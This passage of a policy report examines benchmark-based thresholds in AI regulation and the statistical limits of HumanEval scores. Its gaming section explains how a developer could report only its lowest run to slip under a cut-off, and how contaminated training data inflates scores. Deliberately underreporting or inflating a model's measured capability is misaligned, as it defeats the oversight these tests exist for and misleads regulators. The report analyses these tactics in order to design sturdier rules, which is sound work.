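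### California's benchmark clause

California came close to giving benchmarks a role in law with SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March draft, explains that the bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform similarly to such a model on commonly used benchmarks.

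The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) includes both the full clause and the amendments that deleted it. The clause compared a model with one trained on more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". Because the date fixed the level of ability, the clause would still have covered a later model that reached this level with less compute.

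However, the clause would have been hard to apply. The bill did not name the benchmarks or give a score, and few if any models had used more than 10^26 operations when the senators debated it. A developer would have had to guess how a model of that size would have scored in 2024, and then whether its own model would do as well.

Coverage imposed safety duties but did not in itself limit access. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out "hazardous capabilities", such as significant help with weapons of mass destruction or with cyberattacks that cause at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. If it could not rule them out, it had to protect the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. After training, it had to test the model, and it could not put the model into commercial or public use if an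 unreasonable risk remained that someone would use it to cause such harm. The state could fine a developer up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later violations.

The bill also used benchmarks to define an exemption. A developer could claim it if its model would score lower than a comparison model on all the relevant benchmarks and had no greater general ability. The comparison model had to be either another exempt model or one outside the bill's scope that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. This condition was demanding, since a model that did slightly better on a single benchmark would fail it.

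Critics of the bill feared that the equivalence clause would cover more and more small models as methods improved, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. In June 2024 Wiener removed the clause, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, and added a second condition that the computation cost more than $100 million at market prices.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, objected in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that it would now grow weaker over time instead of stricter. He cited an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, or $110 million on older chips. At the lower price, the bill would apply only above about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and that threshold would double each time the price halved. Mowshowitz did not expect much practical effect at first, because the largest models would soon cost far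 more than $100 million. But the amended bill could no longer cover a cheap model with the abilities of an expensive one.

The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, relies on compute and revenue.

### Benchmarks without a number in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act provides for the use of benchmarks but sets no cut-off score. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators assess with technical tools, including benchmarks. The European Commission can also designate a model below the Act's compute threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

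For that last decision, the Commission must consider seven criteria in *Annex XIII* of the Act. One is the model's results on "benchmarks and evaluations", including how many tasks it can do without additional training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. The others concern the model's parameters, data, training compute, types of input and output, business reach and number of users. The annex sets a numerical cut-off only for business reach, not for benchmark results. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's market once its developer has made it available to 10,000 registered business users there.

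The Commission can therefore switch to a better benchmark without asking legislators to amend the annex. But a developer whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP cannot tell from the text whether a good score will bring the model under the stricter rules. *A proposal to identify high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models*, a study for the Commission, suggests combining the results of several benchmarks into one measure. Even with such a measure, designation would not in itself limit who may use the model.

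The AI companies' own proposals have the same gap. In its review of OpenAI's plan of June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology found that the plan gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure models or define thresholds. Policymakers would have to work out most of the measurement methods and thresholds themselves.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a classified benchmark, its threshold and a voluntary framework for 30-day reviews. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold.

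The order treats powerful cyber models as useful for defence as well as dangerous. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, and mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A high score would delay a model's general release but could also give some defenders earlier access to it. The example rule isn't meant to help defenders get access, and says only that users must pass some form of vetting.

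According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, a voluntary scheme could fall short if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The briefing also notes that the order itself does not define a covered frontier model. It draws a parallel with controls on "dual-use" goods such as lasers and sensors, which have both civilian and military uses.

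### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

The government restricted two models before its threshold was in place. In April 2026, Anthropic had announced that its new model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Mythos and a related model, Fable. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, the controls removed both models from public access.

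The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, instead described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The two accounts may describe the same measure. A company that runs a public chatbot does not usually know its users' nationality, so a ban on foreign users could force it to shut out everyone until it had a way to check.

Access began to return two weeks later. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, Anthropic announced on June 26 that the Department of Commerce had cleared it to release Mythos 5 to a small set of government-approved organisations, but not to the general public.

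OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day under a similar restriction. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a preview for a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* describes the group as a handful of US companies and organisations with White House approval. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default, but called it the best way to work with the administration towards wider access. On July 8, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

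Anthropic and OpenAI ended up with much the same arrangement, in which only organisations acceptable to the government could use the model. Anthropic was subject to a binding legal control, while OpenAI agreed to a request. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI's consent was voluntary in name only, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The timing makes this plausible, but it is an inference about OpenAI's motives. Either way, access to a leading general-purpose model was limited, although the executive order expressly did not authorise the government to require such a limit.

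None of these restrictions is known to have been based on a test score. OpenAI said in its statement that it had shown the government the model's capabilities before the launch, but it did not mention a cut-off. The Congressional Research Service refers only to a model "showing advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies had until August 1 to determine the official threshold, seven weeks after the export controls and more than three weeks after GPT-5.6 got clearance. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the government had done no preparatory work and hired no experts. He called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks that PYMNTS reprinted.

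These episodes show how access limits can work in practice, but they are weak evidence about limits based on a published score. *Trump's shadow AI policy*, an Axios newsletter from June, describes the administration's approach as case-by-case intervention without clear rules, which is nearly the opposite of a fixed threshold. OpenAI learned of its restriction so late that it had to change its launch plans. With a public benchmark and cut-off, it could have tested GPT-5.6 months earlier and planned for the result. The government would have had to restrict every model that met the cut-off, even any it preferred to leave alone.

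| Proposal or measure | Test | Cut-off | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, 2023 | MMLU, or any of several other criteria | 70% | Federal licence |
| PauseAI, early version | MMLU, or size or compute | Expected score above 86% | No training unless safety is guaranteed |
| PauseAI, October 2024 | No named test | Expected to exceed GPT-4 | No training unless safety is guaranteed |
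| SB 1047, before June 2024 | "Commonly used" benchmarks | Level of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 | Safety duties, and no public release while an unreasonable risk remains |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Benchmarks, among seven criteria | None | Duties to test, report and reduce risks |
| Executive Order 14409 | Secret cyber benchmark | Secret | Voluntary early access for the government |
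| Controls on Mythos and Fable, June 2026 | None known | None known | No public access |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June 2026 | None known | None known | Approved organisations only, for 12 days |

### The unpublished framework

In early August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It did not publish the text or say when companies would start using it. Axios's *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The government will share the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

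Some of the framework's contents leaked within days. Axios's *Inside Trump's AI framework*, which relies on people briefed at White House meetings, reports that a model counts as a covered frontier model only if it is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework reportedly does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, only a limited number of employees could use the model, which would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who had access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, not early versions.

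This definition differs from the one the order suggested. The order describes a threshold on a test of cyber abilities, which would cover any model that reached it. "State of the art" is a relative standard, like the one Bleys proposed in 2023, so a model could fall outside the framework because a competitor had released a better one. A smaller company's model might match the hacking ability of Mythos a year after Anthropic reached it and not count as state of the art. Axios's sources expected the framework to exclude many companies with less advanced systems. The classified benchmark may still be used to decide which closed models pose a national security risk, but no public document explains how the two standards relate.

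The exclusion of open-weight models is harder to justify on security grounds. The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, but a test before release could make a difference. Under the reported definition, a developer with two equally capable models, one open and one closed, would submit the closed model, which it could later withdraw, and could publish the open one without review. The rule may reflect the administration's wish to encourage open models, or an expectation that they will remain less capable than the best closed ones. If open models catch up, the framework will fail to cover highly capable models that cannot be withdrawn once released.

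By mid-October the White House had still not released the framework. Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress's article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to its text, and whether it prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. The last question matters to allies who want to test US models themselves, and to foreign hospitals and banks that might hope to become trusted partners.

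### The dispute over secrecy

The order's wording leaves some doubt about whether the NSA director both sets and applies the standard, as the Federation of American Scientists complains. The order tells the agencies to determine the threshold and adds that the director makes "such a determination" in consultation with other officials. Read narrowly, this gives the director only the power to set the threshold. A separate provision lets a developer ask "the Federal Government", with no agency named, whether a particular model meets it. Axios's sources say officials from several offices will take part in the reviews. The NSA director may therefore have less control over individual cases than the federation fears, but everyone involved would still work for the same administration, and outsiders could not check their work.

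There are good reasons to keep the test problems secret. A realistic test of hacking ability might contain working attacks, or flaws that software companies have not yet fixed, and publishing it would help the people the limits are meant to stop. Secret problems are also less likely to end up in training data, by accident or on purpose.

The case for a secret cut-off is weaker. A hostile government that knew the cut-off might learn something about how much hacking ability US officials consider dangerous, and a developer could aim to score just below it. But the number reveals little without the test problems, and developers need some idea of the cut-off to plan a release. Axios reports that companies want to know early whether their models are likely to fall under the framework. The order partly solves this by letting them ask about a model during development, though they may not be allowed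 to see the basis for the answer.

Keeping the rest of the framework secret is the least justified. The order classifies the benchmarking process, but not the framework that tells companies how to take part. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That remark explains why the government was free to withhold the text, but it doesn't identify any harm from publishing it.

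Conner's article for the Center for American Progress concentrates on political abuse. In its hypothetical examples, the government gives one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refuses it to the other, or holds back one company's model while approving a competitor's. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But when the government imposed the export controls, it was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the Department of Defense's attempt to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Without a published test result, outsiders could not tell whether officials had restricted the models because of their capabilities or because Anthropic had made them. A score would not settle every such question, but it would give a court something to examine.

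Centralised review also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems would hold sensitive details of many models, together with data on cyber threats, and so become an attractive target. The high-security storage and access logs in the reported framework would reduce this risk, but a single break-in could still expose the work of several companies.

### Outside assessors and published criteria

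The Federation of American Scientists proposes to keep the benchmark classified but let outsiders with security clearance check how the government uses it. The Department of Defense would appoint some of its federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These are non-profits that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a national security center run by MITRE. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the relevant agencies. Federal officials would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for government use after an outside assessment.

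The proposal's main attraction is that these centers do not depend on money from AI companies. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they have no financial interest in whether a model crosses the threshold. The federation accepts that another step would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centers already have what they need.

However, the critics want more than independence from developers. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would appoint and pay the centers that checked the NSA's standard. The centers' experts could probably catch a badly designed test or a scoring mistake, but they would be in a weaker position to object if senior officials wanted a particular company to fail.

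The federation's second recommendation is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function an organisation performs, after consulting the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. An electricity company could then see whether it qualified for early access and complain if the government refused it. Publishing these criteria would give attackers little help, unlike publishing the test problems.

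Conner would go further and have Congress write the rules. Under his plan, the executive branch could restrict a model temporarily, but it would have to disclose the restriction, a court could review it, and Congress might be able to overturn it. The same safeguards would apply to restrictions on open-weight models. Members of Congress have introduced two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which Conner regards as early attempts at some of this. Court review would address the political abuse that government-funded assessors are badly placed to prevent, but judges would need technical evidence to decide whether a model was dangerous. The assessors could supply that evidence if they could show the judges the classified results.

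## How precisely can a coding pass rate be measured?

If a score decides who may use a model, two honest testers should get the same score, but on HumanEval they often would not. Chance can move a result by several points, because the test has only 164 problems and a model does not answer a problem the same way every time. Their choices of prompt, tools and computing time can move it by twenty points or more.

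### Sampling error with 164 problems

A benchmark contains only a few of the problems that its designers could have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the problems as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool. A model's true rate is the share of the whole pool that it would solve, and its score is an estimate of that rate. When a model either solves a problem or fails it, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the score, is

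√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the pass rate and n is the number of problems. With p = 0.67 and n = 164, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 7 points. A score of 67% is therefore compatible with any true rate from about 60% to 74%.

The example rule restricts a model that solves at least 110 of the 164 problems. A model with a true pass rate of 64% will solve 105 on average, but it has about a 23% chance of reaching 110 by luck. A model with a true rate of 70% has an 18% chance of solving fewer than 110 and avoiding the restriction.

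A longer test would narrow the interval, but halving it takes four times as many problems. An interval of ±2 points needs 0.67 × 0.33 × (1.96/0.02)², or about 2,100 problems, which is 13 times the size of HumanEval. Translating the existing 164 problems into a dozen other programming languages would add less information than writing new ones, because a model that fails a problem in Python will probably fail it in Java too. Miller measured this effect on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in several languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. The standard error was 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 if the questions had been unrelated. MGSM was therefore about as informative as 700 unrelated questions.

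### A fixed test or a wider ability

All of these figures apply to a law that targets a wider ability, such as writing short Python functions in general. A law could instead set its threshold as a score on the test itself, such as 67% on these 164 problems. The problems would then no longer stand for a larger set, and the only uncertainty left would come from randomness in the model's answers. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. Averaging the score over repeated runs reduces this uncertainty.

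Miller's formula for the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) separates the two sources of error:

(V + A/K) / n

V measures how much the model's chance of success varies between problems, A is the average variance of its answers to a single problem, and K is the number of runs. More runs reduce only the second term.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated both terms across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models. The chances of success were described well by a U-shaped beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p. A model almost always solves some problems, almost always fails others, and gets mixed results on relatively few. Under this distribution V and A both equal p(1 − p)/2, so each accounts for half the variance of a single run. The actual split depends on the settings, and Wang found that the randomness of answers usually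 accounts for more of the variance.

If the choice of questions and run-to-run variation contribute equally to the variance, a 67% pass rate from a single run has a 95% interval of about 5 points in each direction as a measure of performance on the fixed test. Averaging ten runs reduces this to 1.6 points, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.5. If the law is concerned with coding ability beyond those questions, the interval is 7.2 points for one run and 5.3 for ten, and it stays above 5.1 however many runs are averaged. A model that averages 64% on the fixed test would cross the threshold on about 15% of single runs, but its ten-run average would cross it less than one time in a thousand.

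Defining the threshold by the fixed test therefore makes the rule much more predictable. Wang compares this kind of test to a driving theory exam with published questions, where the goal is to know the answers to those questions. But nobody proposes restricting a model because it can solve these particular 164 exercises. If the score is meant to show what the model can do for its users, the legal definition hides the uncertainty about how it performs on other problems without reducing it.

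The 67% cut-off is itself a measurement. GPT-4's reported 67.0% does not correspond to a whole number of problems out of 164, so OpenAI presumably averaged several answers per problem, but it published no margin of error. The omission doesn't affect the example rule, which adopts the number as it stands, but it matters for rules that compare one model with another, such as PauseAI's "expected to exceed GPT-4" or the equivalence clause in the early drafts of SB 1047, because both models' scores then contain chance errors. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for calculating margins of error, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

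Wang calculates how far apart two models' HumanEval scores must be for chance to be an unlikely explanation, when each model solves about half the problems. If only the overall scores are compared, the gap must be 11 points. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, because similar models tend to fail on the same problems. Also averaging many answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. A regulator with a relative rule should therefore test both models on the same problems instead of comparing a new result with an old published one.

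### Temperature and the number of attempts

Testers can try to remove the randomness in a model's answers by setting its temperature to zero. The temperature controls how often the model picks a word other than the most likely one. At zero it always picks the most likely word, so two testers should get nearly identical answers.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature because it changes what the test measures. Suppose a model answers a set of true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly across them from one third to one. At the normal temperature, it scores 67% on average. At zero, it always gives the answer it finds more likely, so it gets a question right whenever its chance was above one half, and it scores 75%. The result is easier to repeat, but it no longer reflects how the model performs in normal use.

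Real models show the same effect, although not consistently. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* reports HumanEval pass@1 scores with and without random sampling. WizardCoder-CodeLlama, an open-weight model with 34 billion parameters, scored 73.2% without it and 61.6% with it, even at the best of four temperatures. ChatGPT's score fell from 73.2% to 69.4%, while that of Phind-CodeLlama, also open-weight and the same size as WizardCoder-CodeLlama, hardly changed. Because the example rule doesn't mention temperature, the tester's choice of setting would determine whether WizardCoder-CodeLlama was restricted.

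The number of attempts has a much larger effect. The 34-billion-parameter version of Meta's CodeLlama solved 52% of the problems with one attempt, 82% with ten and 95% with a hundred. Even the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 39% with one attempt to 69% with ten. A cut-off of 67% is therefore far stricter if it applies to the pass rate with ten attempts (pass@10) rather than one.

### Prompts, answer extraction and self-correction

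A tester must extract the program from a model's answer before running it. Chatbots often surround code with explanations, and indentation is part of Python's syntax. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) told the model to reply with only the function body and to start the first line with four spaces. A tester who neither gives such instructions nor repairs the replies will count some correct solutions as failures.

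In their main experiment, Shinn and colleagues had GPT-4 correct its own code. The model wrote a function and up to six tests, and a computer ran the function on those tests. If the function failed, the model wrote a short explanation of what had gone wrong and used it to try again. This raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval from 80.1% to 91.0%. The model had no access to the benchmark's hidden tests and submitted only one final answer per problem, so the researchers report the result as pass@1. A rule that specifies only pass@1 would permit this method.

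Self-correction does not always help. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, it lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 77.1%. The score fell because GPT-4 often stopped correcting a wrong program once it passed the model's own tests. On MBPP, 16% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. A weaker open-weight model, starchat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without self-correction. A regulator therefore cannot test a model without self-correction and add a standard 11 points to its score.

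Testers have published very different HumanEval scores for GPT-4. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists several, including one obtained with LATS, a method that searches through many candidate programs.

| Source of the score | How GPT-4 worked | HumanEval score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Base model, no worked examples | 67.0% |
| Shinn and colleagues | One answer per problem | 80.1% |
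| *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* | One answer per problem, no random sampling | 88.4% |
| Shinn and colleagues | Own tests and self-correction | 91.0% |
| *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* | LATS | 94.4% |

The testers' choices explain only part of the spread, because OpenAI tested the base model and the later testers probably had a somewhat different GPT-4. But the same survey lists GPT-3.5 scores of 48.1%, 68.9% and, with LATS, 86.9%. Two of these scores would put GPT-3.5 on the restricted side of the example rule's cut-off, which is meant to separate GPT-4 from this weaker predecessor.

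### Computing time and software on newer tests

Newer benchmarks have longer tasks, so the tester also has to decide when to stop the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which recent models got far more tokens than testers usually allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 12 points on average. On FrontierMath, raising it from 1 million to 10 million also added 12 points, though the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

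The additional budget raised scores much less on two software engineering benchmarks, by 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual budgets are already large. Repeated submissions made more difference. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers to each task and counted the task as solved if any was right. This raised scores by 10 points on TerminalBench and 14 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with the first submission alone. A user without an answer key may not know which submission to keep, so this method can overstate the benefit. But a user who can check the results, as programmers often can, would get much of it.

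Newer models also scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A legal limit on the budget would therefore understate the abilities of later models more than those of today's.

The problem is particularly relevant to the US government's cyber benchmark. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models that the institute tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that on Cybench, another hacking benchmark, doubling one model's budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference, even though the model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed. The findings are compatible because the models and tasks were different. A tester who saw almost no improvement by 5 million tokens could not conclude that 50 million would be useless.

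The software around a model can matter as much as the budget. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness (software that organises a model's work and connects it to tools) then closed the gap. An access limit based on the first ranking would have restricted Mythos but left its rivals available to anyone who could afford the harness.

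*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) rightly concludes from results like these that a success rate describes a model only under stated conditions, including the surrounding software, the budget and the information the model may see.

### Wrong programs that pass

Two testers who agree on everything can still both be wrong, because HumanEval's few unit tests per problem can miss mistakes in a program. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* introduced EvalPlus, a tool for checking how many accepted programs were correct. For each problem, ChatGPT generated about 30 difficult inputs, and EvalPlus altered these automatically to produce about 1,000 more. It then compared each program's output with that of a carefully checked reference solution. The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem, about 80 times as many as the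 original.

GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, which means 20 of its 145 accepted programs were wrong. ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. One of ChatGPT's faulty programs was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It sorted them but then converted the result to a Python set, which does not preserve order. None of the original tests caught the mistake.

Eighteen of the benchmark's 164 reference solutions were also wrong. One, which checks whether a date is valid, rejects 31 December 1999 because it is missing a pair of brackets. The original tests don't reveal this error, so a model that made the same mistake would pass.

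Four of the 26 models compared reach 67% on the original tests: GPT-4, ChatGPT, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama. Only GPT-4 and Phind-CodeLlama do so on HumanEval+, where Phind-CodeLlama solves 110 problems (67.1%), exactly the number the example rule requires. WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, which are both open-weight, also overtake ChatGPT on HumanEval+.

More runs cannot correct this kind of error, because every run uses the same weak tests. A regulator who adopted HumanEval+ would also have to choose a new cut-off, and could not do so by subtracting a fixed amount from 67%, because GPT-4 lost 12 points and Phind-CodeLlama only 4. A small selection of the improved tests can give a similar result to the full set, however. GPT-4 scored 78.0% with about 16 tests per problem and 76.2% with all of them.

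### What the rule has to specify

A testing procedure can require the tester's best effort, as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. They may, for example, adjust the model's computing time, tools, prompts and fine-tuning. The resulting score is closer to what a determined user could achieve. But the state of the art changes, and a skilled tester will get a higher score than an equally honest one with less experience.

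The alternative is a fixed procedure, which different testers can repeat but which will understate what some users can get out of the model. A rule that depends on a single number needs a fixed procedure so that developers can predict the result and courts can check it. The regulator can still revise the procedure as better methods appear.

For the example rule, the procedure would have to require the tester to use the version of the model that the developer plans to release, the extended tests, a published prompt and the temperature at which the developer offers the model. It would specify how to extract the program from the reply and how many runs to do, perhaps 20, and require the tester to report the average of all of them. The model would submit one final answer per problem. The procedure would also have to specify whether the model may run code before submitting and whether the test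 includes self-correction in the style of Reflexion.

Measuring a pass rate also requires a limit on how much computation the model can use. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* allows 131,072 tokens for a direct answer to a programming problem and a set multiple of that for more elaborate methods, with matching limits on tool calls and time. A token limit is easier to keep constant than a dollar limit, which would buy more computation each year as prices fell.

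McFadyen and colleagues prefer to report ability as a curve over a range of budgets rather than as a single score. An access rule has to pick a point on that curve, and their test for a plateau could help to choose it. They call the remaining growth weak if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one point at the current rate. A regulator could require testers to keep doubling the token budget until a doubling adds less than about 0.3 points, which is equivalent to that threshold. Some models would never reach it at an affordable cost, so the rule would still need a maximum budget.

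### A margin around the line

Even with a complete procedure, some sampling error remains, and the regulator has to decide who bears the risk. It should restrict only models that score clearly above 67% if it wants to be confident that a restricted model really is above that level, or start restricting at a lower score if it wants to be confident that an unrestricted model really is below it.

A margin of 6 points either way gives about 95% confidence for a model exactly at the cut-off. The table shows the effect on two models close to the cut-off, each run once on 164 problems, when the standard is the model's wider ability.

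| The rule restricts a model that solves at least | Chance of wrongly restricting a model with a true rate of 64% | Chance of missing a model with a true rate of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 101 problems (61.6%) | 77% | 1% |
| 110 problems (67.1%) | 23% | 18% |
| 120 problems (73.2%) | 1% | 79% |

Moving the line makes one error rare but the other very common. Only a more precise test reduces both. With 2,100 problems and no margin, each error would occur less than 0.3% of the time.

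The choice of threshold can depend on how easy a mistake is to correct. A company can reverse either error with a hosted model but cannot take back published weights, so it would make sense to use the lower threshold for publishing weights and a higher one for hosted products. A regulator could also leave models below 61% alone, restrict those above 73%, and retest the ones in between on a larger set of new problems, so that most models would need only the short test.

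These margins cover chance errors, which can go in either direction. Weak elicitation usually makes a score too low, and the errors are larger. If self-correction can add 11 points, a model that scores 56% in a plain test might reach 67% with a skilled user. Lowering the line to 56% for every model would restrict many that, like starchat-beta, gain nothing from self-correction. It is better to include self-correction in the test than to guess at an allowance for it.

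According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the EU's code requires developers to quantify a safety margin for each risk before release, taking into account gaps and limitations in their evaluations. Developers decide how large the margin should be. The US government's cyber benchmark is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether its threshold includes a margin.

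## How could the scores be gamed?

A company can often change a model's score without changing how useful the model is. A ceiling rule rewards a score just below the cut-off, while floor rules and advertising reward high scores.

Under a ceiling rule, a company's gain from a low score depends on its customers. A company with a chatbot used by millions would lose most of its market if it could serve only vetted users. A company that sells to a few hundred banks might get them all vetted and keep advertising its high score.

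Almost all the evidence on gaming comes from companies that wanted high scores, because no law has yet given developers a reason to aim just below a published cut-off.

### Choosing which result to publish

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, shows users two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the site let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The version on the leaderboard was also not guaranteed to be the one customers could use. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

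Choosing the best result inflates a score even if all the versions are equally good, because luck affects every score. Under a ceiling rule, a developer could publish the worst result instead. Suppose a model solves 70% of HumanEval's problems on average, and half the variance of a single run comes from randomness in its answers, as in Wang's model. It will solve fewer than 110 problems, and so escape the example rule, on about 10% of runs. If the developer makes ten runs and reports only the lowest score, the model will escape the rule about two times in three.

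### Test problems in the training data

A model can also score well because its training data contained the test problems or close copies of them, which is called contamination. This is often accidental. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), developers may collect a benchmark's files along with the rest of the web, or pick up its problems from blog posts, teaching materials and fine-tuning data. Some developers also include test problems on purpose to raise their leaderboard rankings.

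Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, measured how far this can raise a score. They used a language model to rewrite HumanEval's problems and solutions with different names and coding styles, and translated them into five other programming languages. They trained two small CodeLlama models (7 billion and 13 billion parameters) on these versions.

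| Additional training data | HumanEval pass@1, 7B model | HumanEval pass@1, 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| Problems translated into C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| Problems translated into five languages | 59.8% | 67.1% |
| Problems reworded in Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| The test itself | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4's published score was 67.0%. The 13-billion-parameter model matched it after training on the translations and beat it by 14 points after training on the reworded problems. After training on the translations, it solved 110 problems, the lowest number at which the example rule applies.

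Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for passages that also appear in the test. OpenAI's check for GPT-4 looked for matching strings of 50 characters. In a trial by Yang and colleagues, a search for matching ten-word sequences caught none of the reworded HumanEval problems. Their own method did much better by finding the training examples most similar to each test problem and using a strong language model to check whether they are the same problem.

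With this method they found reworded copies of 31 of the 164 HumanEval problems (18.9%) in a sample of The Stack, a public collection of code, and 14 (8.5%) in a sample of RedPajama, another public training set. The full collections may contain more. They also found 21 in CodeAlpaca, a set of exercises that an OpenAI model generated, so a developer can contaminate a model without copying anything from the web. OpenAI reported that 25% of HumanEval was in GPT-4's training data, so the example rule's cut-off comes from a partly contaminated score.

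Public training sets still contain such copies. *ReMaRL* (2026) describes a near-duplicate of a HumanEval problem in a current collection of programming exercises. The researchers removed it along with 155 other possible matches, but warned that many of these might be common beginners' exercises. *TRACER* (2026) gives an ambiguous example. One HumanEval problem asks whether the brackets in a string are correctly paired, and an exercise in a training set asks for a function that checks whether a string of parentheses is valid. The exercise could be a reworded copy, or its author could have chosen a standard exercise. Removing every problem of this kind would also remove ordinary programming lessons.

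### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides more direct evidence from four recent Chinese base models. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test problem, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other problems from the same test. The researchers counted a problem as leaked only if the model reproduced its full text and the reference solution, and neither was in the prompt.

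Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval this way, including a spelling mistake in one of the problems. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 74%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 9% and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base 7%.

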